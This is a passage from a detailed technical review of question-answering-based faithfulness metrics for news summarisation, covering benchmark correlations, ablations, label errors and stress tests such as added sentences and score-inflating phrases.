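Wang and colleagues paid crowdworkers a dollar per summary to judge 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 239 of XSum articles. One summariser wrote all the CNN/DailyMail summaries, and another, BART, wrote all the XSum ones. Three workers judged each summary one sentence at a time, with the article beside it, and decided whether each sentence was consistent with the article. They were told to accept copied sentences and reject ungrammatical ones. The human score for a summary is the share of its sentences that at least two of the three workers accepted. XSum removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference summary, but Wang and colleagues put it back in the article for both the workers and the metric.

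The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum.

On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.545 with the human scores, compared with 0.297 for the next best metric, a word-overlap score called BLEU-1. On XSum, QAGS had 0.175 and ROUGE-1 had 0.132. With 235 summaries, the usual 95% confidence interval for QAGS on CNN/DailyMail runs from about 0.45 to 0.63, well above BLEU-1's score. On XSum it runs from about 0.05 to 0.30, so the lead over ROUGE-1 could easily be due to chance. The other metrics were also at a disadvantage because they compared each summary with a single human-written reference, while QAGS used the article itself.

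Disagreement among the workers limits how well any metric can correlate with their ratings, but it can't account for a correlation as low as the 0.175 that QAGS got on XSum. If each worker's judgment is a true value plus independent noise, an alpha of 0.34 implies that the average of three judgments would have a correlation of about 0.78 with the true value, and so with a perfect metric. The correlation would be a little lower for a majority vote.

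Wang and colleagues also tested QAGS on a task that other researchers had designed for entailment models. It has 373 source sentences, each with one faithful and one unfaithful summary sentence, and the metric has to score the faithful one higher. QAGS got 72.1% right and the best entailment model, FactCC, got 70.0%, a difference of about eight pairs.

For FEQA, Durmus and colleagues collected ratings of single sentences, leaving out any that copied all or part of a source sentence. They asked annotators first whether a sentence made sense and only then whether it was faithful, which kept gibberish out of the faithfulness ratings. QAGS annotators, by contrast, were told to count ungrammatical sentences as factual errors. On a typical XSum sentence, 70% to 72% of FEQA annotators gave the majority answer, a share that can't fall below 50% when there are two possible answers.

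FEQA had a Pearson correlation of 0.320 on 748 CNN/DailyMail sentences and 0.263 on 286 XSum sentences. Its Spearman correlations were 0.282 and 0.213. ROUGE, which here compared each sentence with the source, reached at most 0.133 on CNN/DailyMail and was slightly negative on XSum. These comparisons are fairer than those for QAGS. They are also harder because they rely less on copied sentences, which metrics can easily judge correctly, so FEQA's lower figure on CNN/DailyMail does not mean it is a worse metric than QAGS. The entailment model, ESIM from 2017, had correlations of only 0.028 and −0.056. Later entailment models did much better on similar data, so FEQA's lead over ESIM is weak evidence that question answering works better than entailment.

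Scialom and colleagues tested QuestEval on SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles by 16 systems. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Scialom and colleagues also used the XSum ratings collected for QAGS. The Pearson correlations with the faithfulness ratings were:

| Metric | SummEval consistency | XSum ratings from QAGS |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, full | 0.420 | 0.290 |
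| QuestEval, equal question weights | 0.437 | 0.304 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0.465 | 0.327 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0.305 | 0.139 |
| QAGS | 0.204 (reimplemented) | 0.175 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.181 (11 references) | 0.132 (1 reference) |

Precision alone agrees with the faithfulness ratings better than the full metric does on both datasets. This follows from the formulas, because the recall score falls when a summary leaves something out, which doesn't make the summary unfaithful, and rises when a summary answers a source question wrongly. Weighting questions by importance also lowers agreement slightly. Recall and weighting do help with relevance, where the full metric has a correlation of 0.392 and precision alone has 0.222. Averaged over all four qualities in SummEval, the full metric has a correlation of 0.335 and precision alone has 0.284. Precision alone is the better choice for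 measuring only faithfulness.

Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variance in the ratings that a straight-line prediction from the metric accounts for. That share is about 22% for QuestEval's best result, 0.465, and for QAGS it is about 30% on its own CNN/DailyMail ratings and 3% on XSum. Except on XSum, QAGS and QuestEval correlate with the ratings much better than word overlap does, but they still leave most of the variation between summaries unexplained.

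QAGS's correlation with human ratings appears to drop from 0.545 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries for which Wang and colleagues collected ratings to 0.204 on those in SummEval. The second figure comes from a reimplementation, which may be weaker than the original. Most SummEval summaries also have top marks for consistency, which leaves less variation for a metric to predict. Another comparison suggests that the dataset matters. When Fabbri and colleagues ran QuestEval on Wang and colleagues' data, its correlation was 0.51, slightly below that of QAGS, although it had been twice as high as QAGS's on SummEval.

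### Comparisons with entailment models

Developers of these metrics choose which datasets to test on and which other metrics to compare against, so several groups have built shared benchmarks. FRANK contains 2,250 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum in which three annotators marked each sentence and classified its errors. SummaC, from Laban and colleagues, combines FRANK, SummEval and four other datasets. It converts every rating to a yes-or-no label, counting a summary as faithful only if the annotators found no error or gave it the highest possible rating.

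Fabbri and colleagues used SummaC to compare QAFactEval and QuestEval with entailment models. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. MNLI is an entailment model that compares each summary sentence with each source sentence and keeps the highest score. SCConv is the trained version of Laban and colleagues' method. CGS consists of paired correct and incorrect sentences.

| Dataset | QuestEval | QAFactEval | MNLI | SCConv |
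|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGS | 59.4 | 75.1 | 67.6 | 60.8 |
| XSum, rated by Maynez and colleagues | 61.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| Polytope | 73.1 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 76.0 |
| FactCC | 66.5 | 84.1 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| SummEval | 68.4 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 78.1 |
| FRANK | 79.8 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 81.6 |
| Average | 68.2 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 74.3 |

QAFactEval's average is 9.6 points above QuestEval's, which the QAFactEval paper describes as a 14% improvement because it divides one score by the other. Part of this gap reflects tuning, since Fabbri and colleagues chose QAFactEval's components on the validation part of SummaC, while QuestEval was developed before SummaC existed. Laban and colleagues had also tuned the main entailment models on this data, but QAFactEval still beats the best entailment model, MNLI, by 2.1 points on average. However, the QAFactEval paper reports a statistically significant improvement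 only for the version that adds an entailment model and trains on human labels, which reached 79.5%.

QAFactEval also has the highest value for most of the correlations in the same study. Its Pearson correlation on SummEval is 0.61, compared with 0.41 for QuestEval and 0.50 for the better SummaC method. It reaches 0.66 on the CNN/DailyMail half of FRANK but only 0.32 on the XSum half. All but one of the other metrics also have lower correlations on the XSum half.

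*TRUE* reaches a different conclusion about which approach is stronger. It converts 11 datasets to yes-or-no labels and reports AUC. Honovich and Scialom, who helped develop Q² and QuestEval, both worked on the study, so the team had no obvious reason to favour entailment. The table shows the results for the five summarisation datasets. ANLI is an entailment model that processes the whole source at once, SCZS is the untrained version of Laban and colleagues' method, and the last column is token F1 between the summary and its source.

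| Dataset | Faithful summaries | QuestEval | Q² | ANLI | SCZS | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 33.2% | 84.0 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 76.1 |
| SummEval | 81.6% | 70.1 | 78.8 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 61.4 |
| XSum, rated by Maynez and colleagues | 10.2% | 65.3 | 68.7 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 46.2 |
| QAGS ratings, CNN/DailyMail | 48.1% | 64.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 63.8 |
| QAGS ratings, XSum | 48.5% | 56.3 | 70.9 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 51.1 |

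Question answering does better on only one of the five datasets, and on the two XSum datasets Q² scores 9 and 13 points lower than ANLI. Across the nine datasets in the study's average, which include chatbot replies and paraphrases, the two approaches score nearly the same: 80.7 for Q², 81.5 for ANLI and 81.4 for SCZS. QuestEval averages 71.4, the same as BERTScore. On the CNN/DailyMail ratings from QAGS, QuestEval scores barely higher than a count of shared words.

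Q² and ANLI both use an 11-billion-parameter model here, far larger than QuestEval's. Size explains only part of the difference, since an ANLI model the size of T5-Large (about 770 million parameters) still averaged 76.8. *TRUE* does not include QAFactEval, so its results don't show whether that metric would have kept its lead over larger entailment models.

Both studies found that the two approaches make different mistakes. In *TRUE*, averaging the scores of Q², ANLI and SCZS raised the AUC to 86.0, 4.5 points above the best of the three alone. This result was more useful to someone choosing a method in 2022 than either study's ranking.

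### Why the rankings change

Which metric does better on the summaries that Maynez and colleagues rated depends on the statistic. QuestEval has a higher Pearson correlation with the ratings than QAFactEval (0.45 against 0.29), but QAFactEval has a higher balanced accuracy (63.1% against 61.9%). The annotators marked individual unsupported words, and the correlation uses a score built from those marks, so a metric correlates better if it separates slightly wrong summaries from very wrong ones, whereas balanced accuracy counts both as unfaithful. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that QuestEval's answerability classifier suits the word-level ratings.

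Results also depend on how ratings are turned into labels. SummaC's original version of Polytope counted omissions and unnecessary additions as inconsistencies. Fabbri and colleagues found that most of these summaries copied their sources and were faithful, so they relabelled them. Under the old labels, a metric could score higher by penalising omissions, as QuestEval does.

SummaC reports results using a threshold chosen for each metric on labelled validation data. Someone with a new kind of summary and no labels has to guess the threshold, and could get much lower accuracy than the published figures. AUC compares metrics without fixing a threshold, but anyone who uses a metric to classify summaries still has to choose one.

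The errors in a benchmark depend on which summarisers it includes. SummEval includes systems that copy whole sentences, and copied sentences are nearly always faithful. FRANK mixes CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and XSum summaries contain many more errors. A metric could do fairly well on FRANK just by telling the two kinds of summary apart, and word overlap alone reaches an AUC of 76.1. This may be why QuestEval's AUC on FRANK is so high, even though its correlation within the XSum half is only 0.24.

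All of these datasets are also old. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) point out in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that most of the summaries come from systems that predate large language models and make different kinds of errors. Good results on them may not carry over to newer summaries.

### Comparisons with language-model judges

Since about 2023, the usual alternative has been to give a large language model the source and the summary and ask it for a rating. Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, reran six metrics on SummEval on a single machine. They chose Spearman correlation, noting that the SummEval study had used Kendall, QuestEval's developers Pearson, and the developers of newer metrics Spearman, which makes published figures hard to compare. For consistency they found:

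| Metric | Type | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with Gemma-3-27b | Language-model judge | 0.62 |
| SEval-Ex with Qwen-2.5-72b | Language model checking single statements | 0.57 |
| G-Eval with Qwen-2.5-72b | Language-model judge | 0.47 |
| UniEval | Model trained on yes-or-no questions | 0.43 |
| SEval-Ex with Gemma-3-27b | Language model checking single statements | 0.43 |
| QuestEval | Question generation and answering | 0.29 |
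| BERTScore | Similarity of word representations | 0.27 |
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary under a model | 0.24 |

QuestEval's result is within 0.01 of the earlier figure that Herserant and Guigue used for comparison, so a faulty rerun is unlikely to explain its low ranking. It was also slower, taking about 8,200 seconds, while G-Eval with the smaller language model took about 3,800 to rate consistency. But the language-model judges were less predictable. Switching language models changed G-Eval's result by 0.15, and the larger model did worse.

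Other recent results show the same spread among judges. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), agreement with SummEval's experts on consistency was 0.648 for Gemma-3 and 0.546 for Qwen-3.5, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 had a balanced accuracy of 59.1% in its SummaC experiments with a single run and 61.4% with a majority vote over three runs, both far below QAFactEval's 77.8%. QAFactEval's figure is not strictly comparable, because Fabbri and colleagues relabelled one dataset and tuned a threshold, but a gap this large suggests that a weak judge is no improvement on the older metric. *Rating Roulette* also found that newer and larger models generally did better and that results varied greatly between datasets.

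A judge model with broad background knowledge can also rate a summary as faithful because it is true, even when the source does not support it. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims. In 3.1% of cases, the model rated a true summary that the altered article did not support above a false summary that the article did support. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. An extractive QA model has less opportunity to make this mistake because it must take its answer from the source.

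The most direct recent comparison for QAFactEval comes from medicine. In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) tested it alongside QuestEval, three other metrics and two language-model evaluators on plain-language summaries of biomedical research. Half of the summaries in their main dataset were written by the researchers themselves, and the other half were copies that GPT-4o had altered to make them false. You and Guo conclude that existing metrics fail on plain-language summaries, especially on sentences that explain a term or give background. Of the 2,740 sentences they annotated, 44% were such explanations, and two-thirds of those had no matching sentence in the abstract.

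You and Guo's test differs from the earlier ones because they count a true explanation as correct even when the abstract does not mention it. QAFactEval is designed to score such explanations lower, which would be right under the definition of faithfulness used for news summaries. You and Guo's metric keeps many of QAFactEval's components, including its QA model and LERC, and also retrieves outside medical texts when a sentence is an explanation. They report that it beats all existing metrics in every setting they tried.

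QuestEval has therefore fallen well behind good language-model judges on the dataset its developers used to promote it. QAFactEval's standing is less certain because its strongest results come from 2021 and its newer test uses a different standard of correctness. News summaries are still difficult for current systems too. *GauntletScore* (2026), a fact-checking system that matches the best published checkers on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, has a balanced accuracy of 76.5% on that benchmark's CNN/DailyMail summaries and 75.0% on its XSum summaries, though some of the remaining errors may be due to incorrect labels.

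### How reliable the human labels are

*TRUE* rechecked samples of the human labels and found errors in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples, 27 of 100 that one or two of the three best metrics had misjudged, and 35 of 80 that all three had misjudged. Even a perfect metric would therefore disagree with about 10% of the labels, and the errors are more common in the difficult cases that separate good metrics from each other. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people reconsider disputed cases after showing them both the original labels and a language model's objections. It concludes that fixed benchmark labels are a limited basis for judging hallucination detectors.

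Some of the errors may be systematic. By definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but an annotator who gives a single verdict on a long summary might accept it because most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias* by having five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries. They then combined the sentence judgments in two ways and checked which had the higher correlation with the human labels. The minimum follows the definition, so a single bad sentence gives the summary a score of 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one bad sentence out of three gets 0.67.

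The mean correlated better with human ratings than the minimum did for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. On the HaluEval collection, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, had correlations of 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, the figures were 0.41 and 0.39, a difference well within the margin of error.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models' own mistakes could produce this pattern even if the human labels were perfect. If a model wrongly rejects one sentence, the minimum drops to 0 while the mean barely changes. They calculated how high a model's error rate would have to be for such mistakes to explain the pattern, then labelled 492 sentences by hand. Every model's error rate was below that threshold.

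They also looked for mistakes in summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator compared the sources with 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, and found an error in 61, such as an invented detail, a swapped name or an overstatement.

Question-answering metrics average their answer scores too, so QAGS, FEQA and QAFactEval all give partial credit to a summary with one bad answer among many good ones. Zhang and colleagues write that agreement with human labels measures "alignment with human behavior, not adherence to the conjunctive definition". If the labels also give partial credit, a metric can agree with them by being lenient, and a stricter metric would appear worse. *TRUE*'s suggestion of taking the lowest answer score instead of the average might then lower a metric's correlation while making it better at detecting unfaithful summaries.

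The effect on the results for news is probably modest. Only 2% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected, compared with 40% in the collection of mostly non-news summaries. Zhang and colleagues left out one-sentence summaries, the kind in XSum, because the mean and the minimum are the same for a single sentence. The QAGS ratings are a special case because workers judged each sentence separately and Wang and colleagues averaged the results, so the human score gives partial credit by design.

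### Good correlations for the wrong reasons

Even with perfect labels, a correlation shows only that scores and ratings rise and fall together. Token F1 would correctly rank the Leeds summary with the false cost below an exact copy of its source, but mostly because of harmless differences in wording. Anyone looking for the mistake in the low-scoring answers would find a correct phrase as often as the false one. Kamoi and colleagues used word-level labels to test whether the answers identify the wrong words, which a correlation with whole-summary ratings can't show.

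Real summaries that stay close to the source's wording tend to be faithful, so a metric that rewards copying will agree with human ratings. To measure how much this matters, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap, and used it to sort summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the classifier was right with high confidence, and hard if it was wrong and its confidence wasn't especially low. All six metrics in the study did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and the entailment method SCConv did much worse on the others, while the GPT-4o-mini judge and the newer trained models did better than those two on summaries of medium difficulty.

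Some of the drop on hard summaries may be due to bad labels. If a label is wrong, a classifier that has learned the usual pattern will probably disagree with it, and the summary will end up in the hard group. *TRUE* found that labeling errors were concentrated among the examples its best metrics got wrong. But bad labels would hurt every metric, so they don't explain why QuestEval fell further than the newer ones.

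A second test in the same study avoids this problem by comparing each summary with a corrected version of itself. People had found errors in the original and fixed them with as few changes as possible, so the source, the topic and nearly all the wording stayed the same. A metric that responds to faithfulness should score the corrected version higher. The GPT-4o-mini judge consistently did so, but QuestEval's scores showed no meaningful improvement.

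## Experiments that change one part of the metric or the summary

Controlled experiments, which change one thing and keep the rest fixed, can test which of a metric's steps produces its agreement with human ratings and whether errors in the summaries lower its scores. A correlation with the ratings doesn't show either. In some experiments, called ablations, researchers replaced one component of a metric, such as its QA model, and measured its agreement with the same human ratings again. In others, they kept the metric the same and edited the summaries by adding an error, correcting one, or changing only the wording.

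### The models and the number of questions

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS with different models, numbers of questions and ways of comparing answers. The table gives each version's Pearson correlation with their human scores. Perplexity measures how badly a question-generation (QG) model predicts the wording of human-written questions, so lower is better.

| Version of QAGS | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
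|---|---|---|
| Standard: QA model with F1 of 81.57 on SQuAD 2.0, QG perplexity 5.48, 20 questions, token F1 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| QA model with F1 of 75.95 | 0.552 | 0.207 |
| QA model with F1 of 84.36 | 0.514 | 0.181 |
| QG perplexity 9.50 | 0.501 | 0.199 |
| QG perplexity 18.56 | 0.479 | 0.164 |
| QG model trained on SQuAD instead of NewsQA | 0.515 | 0.153 |
| 5 questions | 0.416 | 0.156 |
| 10 questions | 0.412 | 0.155 |
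| 50 questions | 0.579 | 0.177 |
| Exact match instead of token F1 | 0.460 | 0.181 |

A better QA model did not raise agreement. On CNN/DailyMail, the model with the highest SQuAD score gave the lowest correlation of the three. With only 235 summaries, the drop may be due to chance, but a rise would be expected if weak question answering were limiting the metric, and there is no sign of one. Wang and colleagues conclude that QAGS is robust to the quality of its QA model, though they add that even their weakest model was strong. SQuAD may also test the wrong skill, since its questions are about single Wikipedia paragraphs and QAGS needs answers from whole news articles.

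The number of questions made the largest difference on CNN/DailyMail, where going from 5 to 50 raised the correlation from 0.416 to 0.579. Each answer is a noisy sign of how faithful the summary is, and averaging many answers cancels some of the noise. If the noise were independent from one question to the next, the correlation with K questions would be

r(K) = r∞ / √(1 + c/K)

Here r∞ is the correlation with an unlimited number of questions, and c is the noise variance of a single question divided by the real variance between summaries. The results for 5 and 50 questions imply that c is about 5.8 and r∞ about 0.61, so using more than 50 would increase the correlation only slightly. The formula then predicts 0.54 for 20 questions, which matches the table, and 0.49 for 10, which is well above the observed 0.412. That gap could be due to chance or to dependence between the questions. On XSum,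 extra questions hardly helped, probably because a one-sentence summary contains few facts and the additional questions mostly cover the same ones.

Scialom and colleagues tested QuestEval with up to 20 wordings of each question instead of one. The average correlation over SummEval's four qualities rose only from 0.344 to 0.356, and the ranking of the summarisation systems did not change. Because running time grows in proportion to the number of wordings, they consider one wording a reasonable choice.

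They also measured the effect of the randomly paired, unanswerable questions in QuestEval's training data. Without these questions, the correlation with consistency on SummEval fell from 0.437 to 0.425, and the correlation on the XSum ratings fell from 0.304 to 0.285. Both drops are small, and the one on XSum comes from only 239 summaries. Training on these questions did make the QA model better at detecting questions unrelated to the text, as intended.

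### The components of QAFactEval

Fabbri and colleagues ran a larger set of ablations to design QAFactEval. They started from their best combination, which had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on the validation set of the SummaC benchmark, and replaced one component at a time.

| Component, with QAFactEval's choice | Replacements, with balanced accuracy in percent |
|---|---|
| Answer spans: noun phrases | Longest possible noun phrases 75.7; names and both kinds of noun phrase 75.7; names only 66.4 |
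| QG model: BART-large trained on QA2D | MixQG-base 75.1; MixQG-large 74.9; BART-large trained on SQuAD 74.3; T5-base trained on SQuAD 67.0 |
| QA model: Electra-large | MADE 77.4; Electra-base 77.0; T5-base 76.1; UnifiedQA-base 75.7 |
| Answer comparison: LERC, retrained from a model called QuIP | LERC retrained from RoBERTa 77.3; answerability alone 73.3; original LERC 71.8; token F1 71.7; exact match 68.4 |
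| Unanswerable questions: dropped if the summary has no answer, scored 0 if the source has none | No dropping 73.8; no zero score 72.1; neither 67.4 |

Using only names as answer spans caused the largest single drop, 11.1 points. Summaries contain so few names that most of their content goes unchecked. The differences between the other ways of choosing spans are small.

The QG model mattered almost as much. Switching to T5-base, which QuestEval uses, lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. Part of the drop is due to training data, because BART-large lost 3.2 points when trained on SQuAD instead of QA2D. BART-large trained on QA2D writes long questions that stay close to the summary's wording. About 47% of the words in T5-base's questions are new, and some questions include invented details or are hard for the QA model to answer.

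In one example, the summary says the pundit Paul Merson "is not happy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad last week". The QA2D model produced the clumsy question "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" The QA model answered "Townsend's call-up", which received full marks. MixQG-large asked the more natural "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the QA model answered "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored 0.30. The summary was right, but the shorter question had more than one reasonable answer. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that longer questions help because they give the QA model more context.

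Long questions can also help because they repeat other claims in the summary. For the Leeds summary with the false cost, a long question about the council might be "Who approved a bridge costing 15 million pounds on Tuesday?" The false cost is an inherited error, a false detail copied from the summary into the question. If the QA model detects the mismatch, it will classify the question as unanswerable from the source, and the question will score 0 even though its answer span, "Leeds council", is correct. If this happened to all three questions about correct phrases, the average token F1 would fall from 0.78 to 0.17. The average would then reflect the error much more strongly, but the individual scores would wrongly locate the error in correct phrases.

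This would explain why, in the table, checking only whether the source answers each question gave a higher score (73.3%) than comparing the answers by token F1 (71.7%), even though both methods gave unanswerable questions a zero. Answerability alone would be a poor test with short questions, since the source does give the cost of the bridge. With long questions, the QA model checks much of the summary in determining whether there is an answer.

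Both rules for unanswerable questions improved the metric's performance. The zero score catches intrinsic errors that the metric would miss if the QA model were forced to answer, and the filter keeps badly written questions from lowering the scores of faithful summaries. Removing both rules lowered performance by 10.1 points, slightly more than the combined 3.7 and 5.4 points from removing each alone. The filter is stricter than its name suggests, because it drops any question for which the QA model's answer from the summary has a token F1 below 0.60 with the original span. Fabbri and colleagues chose that cut-off by looking at examples.

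The experiment that replaced the QA model changed only how answer phrases were chosen. Electra-large still judged which questions were answerable in each run, and the other models supplied phrases only for those questions. Performance fell by at most 1.8 points, which seems consistent with the QAGS result but shows only that phrase selection isn't what limits performance. Judging answerability is also a question-answering skill, and the last row of the table shows that it has a large effect.

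Small differences in these results mean little. Fabbri and colleagues set the thresholds on 80% of the validation data and measured accuracy on the rest, about 1,070 summaries. In three of the six datasets, fewer than 20 of the summaries used to measure accuracy have the rarer label, yet balanced accuracy gives them half the weight. The effect of each component may also depend on the others. For instance, answerability might matter less with shorter questions, but testing every combination would have been impractical.

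### Better comparison of answers

A metric should improve if it gets better at recognising that two answers mean the same thing. To test this, Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, put four methods of comparing answers into two metrics, FEQA and QAEval. QAEval takes its questions from a human reference summary and measures how much of the reference's content a machine summary covers. For each metric, they labelled by hand whether 200 pairs of answers from SummEval had the same meaning, and then measured how well the metric agreed with SummEval's ratings.

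| Comparison | FEQA: pairs judged correctly | FEQA: Pearson correlation | QAEval: pairs judged correctly | QAEval: Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 76.0% | 0.17 | 78.5% | 0.19 |
| Token F1 | 91.0% | 0.20 | 79.5% | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 82.5% | 0.15 | 79.5% | 0.26 |
| LERC | 88.5% | 0.18 | 88.0% | 0.24 |

The learned methods can recognise paraphrases that share no words. For "emergency responders" and "paramedics", token F1 gives 0 and LERC gives 0.62. This helps QAEval more than FEQA, because QAEval compares a machine summary with one that a person wrote in different words. FEQA compares a machine summary with its source, and the systems in SummEval copied so heavily that counting shared words was usually enough.

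Even QAEval's correlation was no higher with LERC than with BERTScore, although LERC judged 8.5 percentage points more answer pairs correctly. A version of QAEval that accepted every answer the QA model found, without any comparison, had a correlation of 0.26, equal to the best in the table. Deutsch and Roth point out that SummEval's summaries average 4.7 out of 5 for consistency, so an answer is rarely wrong once the QA model has found one. On a second collection, from a 2008 summarisation contest, the QA model was less accurate, and comparing answers improved agreement when they averaged each system's scores.

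QAFactEval's gain of 5.8 points from replacing token F1 with LERC is compatible with these results, because it came from retraining LERC from stronger pretrained models. Deutsch and Roth used the original LERC, which Fabbri and colleagues also found no better than token F1 (71.8% against 71.7%). Fabbri and colleagues' data also contains many more unfaithful summaries than SummEval does, so a better method of comparing answers has more errors to catch.

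### Adding and correcting errors

All these ablations measure success by agreement with human ratings. Editing the summary tests more directly whether a metric responds to errors. *GO FIGURE* (2020) proposed five conditions that a faithfulness metric should meet, including agreement with human ratings and sensitivity. Sensitivity means that scores should fall as a summary becomes less faithful.

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao et al., 2022) applied this idea to pairs of summaries that differ by a single error. Crowdworkers were asked to introduce one error into human-written summaries of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles with the smallest possible edit, which produced 889 pairs. In one pair, Manchester City and Chelsea want to boost their quota of "homegrown" players in the original summary and "foreign" players in the edited one. QuestEval correctly scored the edited version lower, but the entailment model FactCC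 did not. The study tested 12 metrics, including Q² and QAFactEval.

Ma and colleagues measured how often each metric gave the unfaithful summary in a pair the lower score, and how well it distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries across the whole collection. The metrics that did best on the pairs tended to do poorly on the whole collection. This can happen because harmless differences between summaries can change scores more than an error does. With token F1, for example, the Leeds summary scores 0.87 with its cost corrected, but a summary that had the wrong cost and otherwise repeated the source's exact phrases would score 0.92.

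Across the collection, the metrics had AUCs of 50% to 70%, compared with 70% to 84% on earlier benchmarks of machine-written summaries. Intrinsic errors were hard for all the metrics to detect. Ma and colleagues found that summarisation models were less likely to produce the edited summaries than the errors in earlier benchmarks, so the AUCs were lower partly because the mistakes were of a different kind.

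Ramprasad and Wallace tested the same thing in the other direction with corrected summaries, and QuestEval's average score did not change. The GPT judge and two trained checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, responded most strongly to the corrections. QuestEval was the only metric in the study that generates questions. The paper shows the sizes of the changes in charts but does not give the values.

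QuestEval's formula suggests that its average could stay the same if some corrections replaced a false detail and others deleted one, since the gains and losses could cancel out. Replacing the false cost in the Leeds summary with the true one raises the precision score and doesn't change the recall score, so the total rises from 0.76 to about 0.80. Deleting the cost also removes the error, but lowers the total to 0.55.

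### Harmless edits and extra sentences

The same study included edits that should not affect faithfulness. GPT-4 paraphrased or simplified the summaries, reordered sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or added negations that kept the meaning. All the metrics tended to give lower scores after the negations, and scores from MiniCheck, the GPT judge and UniEval fell the most. Some of GPT-4's edits may have introduced real errors, though Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

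The most revealing edit for QuestEval added a sentence to the summary without correcting the original error. GPT-4 copied in the source sentence least related to the summary. Scores on most metrics rose, often by at least as much as when the error was corrected. QuestEval and the entailment method SummaC-Conv had the largest increases.

A metric that averages over questions has to behave this way. Suppose a summary has n questions with an average score of m, and an added sentence yields k more questions, each with a score of s. The new average is

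(n × m + k × s) / (n + k)

and the change is k × (s − m) / (n + k). Copied text should score close to 1, because the source contains the same words as the question and its answer. Any summary with an average below 1 will therefore gain from copied text, and the gain is larger for summaries with lower scores.

Suppose the Leeds article also had the sentence "The mayor thanked the engineers on Monday." Copying it into the summary with the false cost would add three questions, each scoring 1, and raise the average from 0.78 to 0.88. That is slightly above the 0.87 that the original summary would get if its cost were correct. The effect is similar in QAGS, which keeps the number of questions at 20, because questions about the new sentence displace some of the others. If eight of the 20 were about the new sentence, the score would be 0.87. In QuestEval, the added sentence raises the precision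 score in the same way and may also raise the recall score, since the summary now contains the answers to more questions from the source.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score should measure. An added supported fact should raise the score under SummEval's definition of consistency, but should leave it unchanged under the stricter definition of faithfulness. It would leave the score unchanged if the metric took the lowest answer score, as *TRUE* suggested.

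Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores with text that has no factual content. They looked for word pairs unusually common in high-scoring summaries and chose the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence declaring that the summary agreed with the document. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. In one case, AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

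QuestEval was not among the metrics that could be manipulated in this way, probably because of its averaging formula. A question such as "What is consistent with the information the document discusses?" has no answer in a news article, so its s is 0 and the average falls. Added text can inflate a question-answering score only if it contains something the source confirms, and the easiest way to do that is to copy sentences from the source.

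This matters if developers use such a score to choose or train summarisers. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that metrics without a human reference should be used for diagnosis rather than to measure progress, because a system can search for whatever output scores highest. If the score is an average over questions, that search would favour a larger k, since the formula approaches 1 as k grows even if the original error stays in the summary.

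More recent stress tests have mostly left out metrics that generate questions. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) made seven kinds of harmless edit to summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. The edits changed the scores of all six metrics they tested to some degree, but none of these metrics generates questions.

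### What caused the scores to change

QuestEval's and QAFactEval's scores both correlate above 0.4 with the share of word pairs that a summary has in common with its source. Ramprasad and Wallace caution that this doesn't prove either metric relies on copying. Since copied summaries tend to be faithful, a metric that detected errors perfectly would show a similar pattern.

The edited summaries separate the effect of copying on QuestEval's scores from the effect of faithfulness. Adding copied text raised the scores even though the errors remained, while correcting the errors with little change in wording left the average score the same. The scores can still change in response to individual errors, as they did with the "foreign" players.

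The ablations of QAFactEval show that noun phrases, long questions and the rules on answerability make it agree better with human labels. But a component that simply rewarded copying could have the same effect, so the ablations can't settle how much of the metric's higher accuracy comes from detecting errors. Running the correction and added-sentence tests on QAFactEval would show this.

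## What reading the generated questions and answers shows

A change in a score doesn't show whether a metric reacted to an error or to the wording around it. The developers of question-answering metrics suggest checking this more directly by reading the questions and answers behind the score. They consider the ability to do this an advantage over entailment models, which return only a probability.

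### The developers' claims

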